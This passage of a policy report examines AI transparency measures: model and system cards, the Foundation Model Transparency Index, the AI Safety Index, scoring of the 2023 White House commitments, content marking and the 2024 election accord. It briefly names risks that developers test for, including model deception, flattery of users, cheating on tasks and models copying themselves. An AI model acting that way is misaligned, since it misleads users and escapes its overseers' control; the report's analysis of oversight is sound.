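Two more recent studies looked at what cards contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for models of various types and sizes. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download.

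| Study | Models or cards examined | Share with a card | Coverage of safety or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | All 74,970 models, October 2022 | 43% | 17% of cards had a limitations section |
| Bhat and colleagues | 50 cards of popular models, 2022 | Not measured | 2% discussed ethics or bias |
| Laufer and colleagues | All 1.86 million models, 2025 | 67% | Not measured |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards, 2025 | Not measured | About 65% mentioned safety evaluation |
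| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 99.6% | 75% had safety-specific fields |

The figures in the third column differ mostly because they cover different sets of models. Hugging Face hosts many abandoned experiments that nobody else uses, and these lower any average that counts every upload equally. In 2022, only 43% of models had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Either percentage can fairly describe how common model cards were, depending on whether the question is about developers' habits or what users find.

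The differences in the last column owe more to method. Bhat and colleagues read each card and counted only those that discussed ethics or bias. Liang and colleagues counted any card with a section on limitations, which might cover only the longest text a model can process. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related words anywhere in the card, and a card can contain the word "cybersecurity" even if nobody has tested the model's hacking ability. The figures therefore don't show that safety reporting rose from 2% to 75% in four years. Some improvement is plausible, but measuring it would require applying one method to comparable models in both years.

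*Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, a personal research page, applies the same method over time and finds mixed results. Cards grew longer from mid-2023, possibly because of the template released in December 2022. But the share of models that named their training data in the card's header fell from 40% in 2021 and 2022 to about 30%. Newcomers may have been less careful than early users, so the share could have fallen even if no individual developer disclosed less.

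The template has not standardised the structure of the cards very well either. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the 100 cards they examined, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. A buyer comparing two models has to look for the same fact in different places.

### System cards

A model card describes only the model, but people use whole products. A chatbot also has filters, hidden instructions and connections to other software, any of which can make it safer or more dangerous. System cards, introduced in response, are longer reports that cover a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, and often the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea and notes that Meta published 22 system cards on topics such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts.

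OpenAI has moved from model cards to system cards. The list that Ozoani and colleagues compiled in 2022 includes model cards for its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, but a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their major models. Google has kept the name "model card", and Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a "transparency note".

Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation of five leading developers in late 2025 and identified what each emphasised. The developers have since released newer models.

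| Model | Safety topics emphasised |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Red-teaming by outside organisations, biological risk, cybersecurity, deception, flattery of users |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Risks from agents, hacking, alignment, cheating on tasks, the model's internal workings and welfare |
| Google's Gemini 3 | General safety tests, severe risks from frontier models |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusal of harmful requests, resistance to attack, dangerous uses of scientific knowledge |
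| Meta's Llama 4 | Safeguards, critical risks |

By then all five developers covered severe risks in some form, and most described safeguards or attempts to defeat them. Coverage of deception was less standard. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models, using a checklist based partly on the EU AI Act and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Across all 50 models, the documentation lost 148 of the 200 points available for deception. It also lost 124 points on hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, and 116 on child safety.

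xAI was among the developers that scored around 80% overall, although it had earlier released Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring covered only how complete the documents were. A developer could report in full that its model was dangerous and do very well.

The 2018 paper deserves limited credit for these safety sections. It helped establish that a document should accompany a release, but its template was designed around smile detectors, was mostly about fairness between groups, and had no heading for weapons, hacking or deception. Chae and colleagues found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256 of their 500 cards, and terms related to harmful bias in 183. Anthropic's tests follow its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a more likely source for the safety sections than the 2018 template.

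### A compulsory statement at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and consequences for society. The instructions suggested a few topics, such as who might benefit and who might lose out, but gave little guidance on how to investigate them. Authors who thought such a discussion did not apply to their work could say so.

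Machine-learning papers had rarely included a section on their effects on society before NeurIPS required one, so the requirement clearly led researchers to write these statements. NeurIPS could enforce the rule by rejecting papers, while Hugging Face has chosen not to use its comparable power. But a mathematician with a new proof about learning algorithms could satisfy the NeurIPS rule with a paragraph of speculation about the proof's effects on society.

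In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions on topics such as limitations, negative effects on society and reproducibility. The checklist was easier to complete, and reviewers could compare each answer with the paper. It was also less demanding in one way, because an author who had written two sentences about negative effects could truthfully answer "yes" to having discussed them.

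### What the author still decides

A template can determine whether a document exists and, to a lesser extent, how it is arranged, but the person filling it in still decides how much to disclose. Bhat and colleagues give two examples, both from the business software company Salesforce. In the ethics section for one of its messaging tools, Salesforce said it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, and discussed nothing further. The card for its language model CTRL described evaluations by outside organisations and detailed steps against misuse. Both cards had an ethics section, so a survey that only checked headings would rate them the same.

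Chae and colleagues likewise found that the use of safety terms depended mainly on who had built the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of them than cards for Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation among the 500, so users do not seem to be pushing developers towards fuller cards. The EU's model documentation form, by contrast, puts legal pressure on developers.

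Writing time is probably not the main obstacle, since one employee could produce a detailed card in 40 minutes. Testing is much more expensive, and a developer who never tested different groups separately has no such results to report. Hugging Face's template still recommends including them, but according to its instructions, developers mostly use the section for overall scores. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern. The 2018 paper's most distinctive request is therefore among the least followed, even though the paper's name for the document now appears on more than a million web pages.

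Prompting developers while they work may help more than giving them a form at the end. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that displays the model card's headings beside the code, explains each one and warns about empty sections. They gave it to eight of 16 data scientists who were updating a model and its card. Three of the eight added a section on ethics, and none of the others did. Even if the tool had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were in that group, so the result is only suggestive. All 16 had just been reminded about model cards. The session also lasted only about an hour, and developers who see the same prompts every day might learn to ignore them.

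## Public transparency scores

Public scores go further than templates such as the model card. Researchers list the facts they think a developer should publish, check which ones it has published, and rank it against its competitors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023, is one of the few attempts to do this repeatedly for AI companies. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that companies build into many products.

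### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what counts as an answer, and a sample answer.

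The team asks each company for a report that responds to all 100 indicators. If an important company refuses, the team searches its public documents and writes the report itself. Two researchers score every answer separately and then discuss disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 scores before discussion. Each company sees its draft scores and can contest them or disclose more. In 2025 this process raised the average score by almost 10 points. The team then publishes the final scores and the reports behind them.

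One indicator covers who supplied the computers that trained the model. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure, which is all the indicator requires. In 2025 it named no supplier and got no point, even though its partnership with Microsoft was well known, because the scorers do not fill in answers for a company. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) requires a developer to name the hardware's owner even if it thinks the answer is obvious, so that anyone could repeat the scoring and get the same result. Nine of the 13 companies earned the point in 2025.

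### Why the averages are hard to compare

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Top score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who wrote the reports | The index team | The companies | 7 companies; the index team for the other 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Much of the sharp rise and later collapse in average transparency scores comes from changes in method. In 2024 companies could supply facts that no search would have found, and without the points for those facts the average would have been about 44. That is still higher than the earlier average of 37, but the difference may partly reflect changes to the list, which six developers had joined and two had left, and the fact that companies know their own documents better than outsiders do.

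In 2025 the team made many of the indicators stricter. For example, a developer now has to list the capabilities it specifically aimed for in the later stages of training to earn a point that a description as broad as "text generation" could earn before. The list of companies also changed. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell only from 55 to 49, and the harder indicators could account for all of that. The 17-point drop in the headline figure is therefore weak evidence that the industry as a whole became more secretive, although some companies clearly did.

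Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Participation also affects the scores, since companies that wrote their own 2025 reports averaged 54 and the rest averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects the second group's general reluctance to disclose, which would have lowered their scores even if they had written reports.

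### What companies revealed in 2024

The best evidence that the index changed what developers did comes from the 2024 reports, in which developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model.

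These disclosures are unusually easy to attribute to the scores, because much of the information first appeared in reports that the researchers had requested, under the researchers' own headings. Writer, for example, probably would not otherwise have published its electricity use that spring. Customers deserve some of the credit, since several developers told the researchers that they took part after customers asked about transparency.

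Some disclosures were worth much more than others. Companies disclosed the most new information about labour, largely because several stated that they had not used outside workers to create training data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool was inaccurate, and its total score rose by one point.

It is less clear whether the public scores themselves had any effect. Bommasani and colleagues cite an audit of face recognition software by Raji and Buolamwini (2019) that suggests public criticism can work. An earlier study had exposed large gaps in how well three companies' systems worked for different demographic groups. A year later, all three companies had narrowed those gaps considerably, but two systems that the earlier study had not covered still had gaps about as large as the first three originally had.

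The transparency index shows no such pattern. In 2024, the eight developers that had also been scored in 2023 averaged only one point more than the six newcomers. The request for a report and the weeks of emails and calls that followed may have prompted the disclosures, with embarrassment over the 2023 scores contributing little. But the two groups aren't fully comparable, because the newcomers had all volunteered and could study the published indicators before writing their reports.

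### How much of it lasted

Most of these disclosures are about one model, so the company has to make them again for the next. The scores of the nine companies in both recent editions show how differently those companies behaved.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
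| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

Meta lost points in every part of the index. It published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. In 2024 it gave the type and number of chips it had used for training, but in 2025 it gave the type and total hours of use without the number. The stricter indicators cannot explain these omissions.

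Mistral's 37-point drop is harder to interpret because it combines a change of business strategy, less effort on the index and stricter indicators. The 2024 score was for a model that anyone could download, while the 2025 score was for a closed one. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but left the 2025 report to the index team. In 2025 it earned no points for information on the data, labour and computing power behind its model.

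IBM moved the other way and earned six points that no other company did. It published the cost of building its model, about $10 million. Almost all of its answers copy the format of the index team's sample answers, which is good evidence that the index shaped what IBM wrote, but not that it made IBM want to be open. That motive may have come from its customers, since IBM sells to businesses and advertises "enterprise-grade trust". The other two leaders, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses.

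Carbon emissions provide a small test of whether disclosures last. Writer and AI21 Labs both published their training emissions for the first time in the 2024 reports. In 2025, Writer disclosed its emissions again, but AI21 Labs referred readers to its cloud suppliers' sustainability programmes instead of disclosing its own.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, and all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Anthropic responded to 27 indicators by saying the information was proprietary.

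The 2025 edition did produce some new disclosures on security. The White House scoring study, which uses the index's method, found that by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described such measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues report that some of the eight disclosed their measures because of the index.

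Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, but no new edition seems to have appeared by early December. It is therefore too early to tell whether Meta or Mistral disclosed more because of their low 2025 scores.

### Scoring disclosure or safety

Like the documentation scores by Mamirov and colleagues, the index measures disclosure, not safety. A developer earns as many points for disclosing its water use in training as for disclosing a risk test. Only ten of the 100 points come from the two groups of indicators on the model's risks and the developer's measures to reduce them. OpenAI earned seven of these ten points but scored 35 overall, while Writer earned four and scored 72.

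The researchers accept most of this. In a passage first published with the 2023 edition, they wrote that transparency "does not equate to responsibility", that companies can game a score, and that some use openness to distract from more serious questions. They reply that journalists, customers and regulators can press a company more effectively when they know what it does, and that employees who want more openness can point to a specific target. The stricter 2025 indicators also make gaming somewhat harder, since "text generation" no longer earns a point. This defence is reasonable, but it means any safety benefit depends on other people using the information. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues still described better outcomes for society as a hope.

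### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety more directly. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including test results, safety frameworks and past incidents. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C, and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

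The experts could give each indicator whatever weight they liked, so the grading is harder for an outsider to repeat than a count of yes-or-no answers. Two indicators are odd measures of safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The index also depends on what companies disclose, which the institute cannot verify.

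The institute wants the grades to create "reputational pressure", and they do attract press coverage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the July edition's finding that the largest companies had weakened their commitments. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. These were the four highest-ranked companies, so any pressure from the grades was not enough to make them keep one of their most important promises.

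The nearest thing to a policy change that followed a score is Anthropic's publication of its policy on whistleblowing, where an employee reports wrongdoing or danger. OpenAI had published its own policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) noted that no other company had done so. Campaigners cited the index in an online appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, which named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral as companies without a public policy. By November 2025, Anthropic had told the institute that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and its policy was public by July 2026.

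The timing is consistent with the index having influenced Anthropic, but other explanations fit too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a news article written just before Anthropic published the policy, describes a lobbying campaign by the AI Whistleblowing Initiative and does not mention the index. That September, California's governor had also signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The campaign and the index were not fully separate, since the initiative supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. No company seems to have publicly credited either index with a policy change. Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral faced the same criticism as Anthropic but had not published a whistleblowing policy by July 2026.

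The institute's survey is more likely to have changed what companies disclose. The institute publishes the replies in full, and Anthropic described parts of its whistleblowing policy in its reply before it published the policy. But answering is voluntary, and five of the nine companies replied in 2026. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

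## The 2023 White House commitments

The White House commitments allow a fairer test of companies than a public score based on researchers' criteria, because the companies agreed to the text themselves. Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023. They were the first major promises on AI from leading companies to a government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments, five of which apply only to models above a certain level of ability.

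| Commitment | What the companies promised | Only for models above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Internal and external testing for misuse, harm to society and national security risks | Yes |
| 2. Information sharing | Sharing information about risks with companies and governments, and founding or joining a forum on safety standards | No |
| 3. Model security | Protecting the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and insiders | Yes |
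| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses | Yes |
| 5. Content marking | Ways for users to tell whether images, video or sound came from AI | Yes |
| 6. Public reporting | A report on each major new model's abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | Yes |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy, child protection and safety | No |
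| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support for AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | No |

The July text set the threshold at "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models as examples of that frontier. This exempted every model already on the market and any later model that failed to beat the best of them, so a company behind the leaders could keep releasing models without having to test them. The text also leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023, which would cover most large models released since, or the date of each release, which would cover only models more powerful than all earlier ones.

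Eight more companies signed a revised text in September 2023. This version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares each new model with the signatory's own best model instead of the industry's. That closed a large gap, since companies such as Adobe and Salesforce were unlikely to overtake GPT-4. But the revision also loosened the promises on red-teaming and information sharing, which now had to be "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", so a company could cite a contract to justify withholding information. Apple signed alone in July 2024.

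Neither version of the commitments requires a company to report on how it is keeping them, and the White House did not set up a way to check. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that an executive order on AI was coming. The US government later rescinded that order but left the commitments in place.

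### Scoring 16 companies

There was no official record of compliance, so Wang and colleagues assembled their own. They searched each company's public documents for evidence on their 30 yes-or-no questions, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company's score depended only on what it had chosen to publish.

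Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team then settled the rest. The researchers describe the 75.6% rate as "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Companies passed about half of the questions, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

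The average score was 53%. (Other versions of the abstract give 52% and 54%, but the published grid of answers has 256 passes out of 480, which is 53.3%.)

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
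| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The text of the study puts Palantir and Scale AI at 37%, but its averages use the higher figures in the grid.

The scores cover each company's main model at the end of 2024, but the commitments may not have applied to some of those models. For Microsoft, the researchers scored Phi-4, a small model that was probably not more powerful than the frontier of July 2023, so Microsoft could fairly argue that its commitments did not cover it.

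### How one sentence became four questions

The seventh commitment shows how much the scorers had to add. Its main sentence begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", then lists safety research, privacy, protecting children and managing risks. It doesn't specify how much of any of these would be enough. Wang and colleagues divided the sentence into four questions and wrote a criterion for each.

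| Words in the commitment | What a company had to show | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | A team with that role, and evidence that it has the resources and authority to act | 2 |
| "advancing AI safety research" | Research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 |
| "advancing privacy" | Steps to reduce privacy risks from a model's answers or from stored user data | 10 |
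| "protecting children" | Work with groups such as the charity Thorn against child abuse material, and services designed to prevent abuse | 11 |

Small changes to these criteria would have changed the scores a lot. OpenAI failed the first question because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but did not mention a trust and safety team. If the scorers had accepted any senior body responsible for safety, OpenAI might well have passed.

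The scorers were more lenient elsewhere, giving credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta passed the question about protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the researchers point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers came to doubt whether such general commitments mean much.

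### Two figures for one promise

The study gives two averages for the promise to protect model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. It doesn't explain the difference, but readers can work it out from the individual scores.

Security has the lowest average score of the eight commitments, however Palantir is counted. The scorers asked three questions about each of 16 companies, so the maximum was 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned eight points between them. Palantir published no relevant evidence, but the scorers gave it all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it was not a frontier developer. Including those points gives 11/48, or 22.9%. Giving Palantir zero results in 8/48, or 16.7%, which rounds to the 17% in the abstract. The text also lists Palantir among the 11 companies with no points for security, which fits only the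 lower figure. Leaving Palantir out would probably have been fairest, since the questions did not apply to it, and gives 8/45, or 17.8%.

Default points matter more for the study's overall result. Eight companies received all four points for content marking because they had no image or audio models. Amazon received one because its model produced no sound. Including Palantir's three, companies received 36 points for having nothing to mark or protect, about one in seven of all points awarded. Without the four questions on marking, the average score across all companies falls from 53% to 47%.

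### Early signatories and Forum members

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the Forum's six members at the time were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average. One company is too few to show whether signing early produced better conduct, but Inflection's score doesn't support that idea.

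Extra time doesn't explain the gap either, since the July group had about 17 months before the scoring ended and the September group had over 15. Forum membership was enough to pass two questions about sharing non-public information, but removing those questions only narrows the gap between members and non-members from 34 percentage points to about 30.

Selection is a better explanation. In May 2023, before there was a text to sign, the White House invited the chief executives of four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation": Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four founded the Forum in July and later took the top four places in the scoring. Promises about dangerous capabilities and stolen weights also suited their work much better than Palantir's. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise the White House for asking the same things of companies with such different businesses.

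Some of the promised practices were already common among these companies. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a commentary from the time by the law firm Slaughter and May, said that the signatories would already be red-teaming their models before release and that several already published some information about them.

The study was not designed to detect change. It has no scores for the period before July 2023 and none for developers that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI. Some of its evidence is older than the commitments. Salesforce passed the question on protecting children with a source from 2019, and Meta passed the questions on climate research and on education with sources from 2022. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to clarify which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

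The Forum is more likely to have resulted from the commitments, which required companies to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards. Four signatories founded it in the same month. But the companies had negotiated the text, and they may have agreed to that clause because they were already planning a forum.

### Marking AI-generated content

The fifth commitment is easier to trace in products than the others because outsiders can look for marks on images. Companies mainly use two methods. One is a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can detect, as with Google's SynthID. The other is a signed record, attached to the file, of how it was made and edited. The best-known format, Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software can detect tampering with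 the record, but a screenshot doesn't include it.

Under the commitment, companies may use either method. The mark should identify the service or model but not the user, and companies should provide a tool for checking whether their own system made something. The commitment doesn't cover text or obviously artificial sounds, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. Its largest loophole is that companies have to mark content only from products introduced after they have developed a marking system, and there is no deadline for developing one. A company without such a system would therefore not have to mark anything.

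Marking nevertheless has the highest average in the study, 92%, though half of the 16 companies passed by default. The other eight, which have image or audio models, averaged 84%.

| Company | Images or video | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Passed by default |
| Apple | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
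| Stability AI | Yes | No |

Seven of the eight companies could show some marking of images or video, and five could show some for audio. Apple had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but five months after signing the commitments it had published no evidence that it had done so.

These are rates for companies, and the share of AI-generated files that carry a mark could be much lower. Microsoft received a pass for audio because it watermarks speech from one feature, which copies a person's voice. Meta received a pass for introducing a technique for watermarking speech, which is weaker evidence that its products watermark speech. Amazon says that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark, but the study relied on Amazon's word for that. None of the scores measures how often a mark survives cropping, compression or reposting.

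Some of this work began before the commitments. Microsoft co-founded C2PA in 2021, and Google launched SynthID in August 2023, a month after signing, so it must have started the research earlier. The later changes are more likely to be effects of the commitments. Google, OpenAI and Amazon all joined C2PA after signing, and by the end of 2024 six of the eight companies with image or audio models sat on its steering committee. Joining C2PA closely matches the commitment to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

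But developers also faced other pressures to label AI-generated content, especially from the 2024 elections. In February 2024, OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* reported that Meta planned to label images from leading AI tools within months, while the labelling of audio and video lagged behind. Meta, Google and TikTok already required users to disclose realistic AI-generated posts, and TikTok had adopted this related practice without signing the White House commitments. Google also extended SynthID to text, which the commitment does not cover, so it evidently had its own reasons for developing the tool.

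Since 2026 it has been even harder to tell whether companies mark AI-generated content because of the White House commitment. The EU introduced legal duties to mark such content that year, and a code of practice on marking now has more than 180 signatories. A company that sells the same image generator in Europe and the United States may find it simpler to mark everything, regardless of the commitment. The commitment's effect is therefore best judged over the two and a half years before 2026, although companies could already see the EU rules coming.

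### What the companies said they had done

A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had acted on each promise. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the replies showed more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. The later scoring mostly matches this, although both depend on what companies said about themselves.

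The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, obtained more detailed accounts by writing to companies in December 2024. Amazon replied that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". Google described its promises as "building on work that we started back in 2014". Both replies suggest that the companies saw the commitments as continuing existing work, though a company has little reason to tell an outsider that it needed outside pressure to act.

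Google's letter lists new activities, including a $10 million fund for safety research, set up with the Forum's other founders and philanthropic partners. Other entries are weaker because they offer newer promises as proof that Google kept older ones. As evidence that it had kept its promise to share information, Google cited its signature on the Seoul commitments of 2024. Under content marking, it cited an accord on elections.

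In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the first anniversary of the commitments, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. The text was so vague that a company could set up a bug bounty that excluded many problems with its models and still arguably comply. The article also reported that Meta did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. Meta said it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

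The article and the study disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered problems with its models. According to Transformer, it excluded them, contrary to the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, citing a 2023 company page as evidence that the programme did cover them. Unless OpenAI changed the programme's terms in between, at least one of the two must be wrong about what it covered.

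Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week. An OpenAI whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming in the study, which examined the published report on a later model, o1, and excluded press reports by design. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI could have rushed its tests of GPT-4o and still published a full description of its tests of o1. The study could detect only the published description.

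### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, technology companies made another set of eight promises, about deceptive AI content in elections. Twenty companies signed at the Munich Security Conference, and the number later grew to 27. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed the White House text, but the new group included social media platforms and the chip designer Arm. The promises included developing marking tools, detecting and labeling deceptive content, and telling the public what the companies were doing. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that the loose wording probably helped to attract such a varied group.

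Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action. The fullest assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which examined three occasions on which companies could report progress:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories, and 85% of companies gave some information.
- In September 2024 the accord's own website published progress updates, but fewer than half of the companies provided one.
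- In December 2024 the Brennan Center wrote to all 27, and 12 replied.

On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments across the three occasions. The average was highest, at 75%, in responses to Warner's letter, perhaps because a senator can embarrass a company more than a think tank can. Only six signatories answered all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The accord included a promise of transparency to the public, so a company that never reported broke at least that promise.

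The ratings for the other promises are weaker evidence. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted each company's claims without checking them. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose reports skipped a commitment. A poor rating therefore usually meant only that a company had not reported on a commitment.

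Google also received two different ratings for its promise to educate the public, though it may have done the same work in both cases. In its update for the accord's website, it wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the reviewers judged the promise partly met. In its letter to Warner, it described election information panels and a €25 million contribution, and they judged the promise met.

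The Brennan Center notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. Crediting the accord for this would require some evidence of what would have happened without it. Deceptive content did circulate, including fake calls in candidates' voices. The accord gave no outsider the right to inspect what the companies had caught or missed.

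## Outside testing of models before release

Under the White House commitments, the public learned about a company's tests mainly from the company. Outside testing before a model's release is a stronger check. Four documents from 2023 and 2024 address such testing in some form.

| Document | Who gives access | To whom | When | To what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The signatories | "Independent domain experts" | For major releases, with no minimum period | Not specified |
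| US executive order, October 2023 | Companies building or planning very large models | The US government | On an ongoing basis, under rules due within 90 days | Test results and security measures, but not the model |
| Bletchley summit statement, November 2023 | No company in particular | Outside evaluators, with governments seeing that tests happen | Before and after deployment | Frontier models |
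| Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The institute | Before and after public release | "Major new models" |

Only the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) created a legal duty. It required the Commerce Department to make companies report if they were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, though Covington (2023), a law firm, noted that the government could later widen the technical definition. Companies had to report their training plans, protection of model weights and red-teaming results. They could do the red-teaming themselves, so the order let officials see the results without giving any outsider the model.

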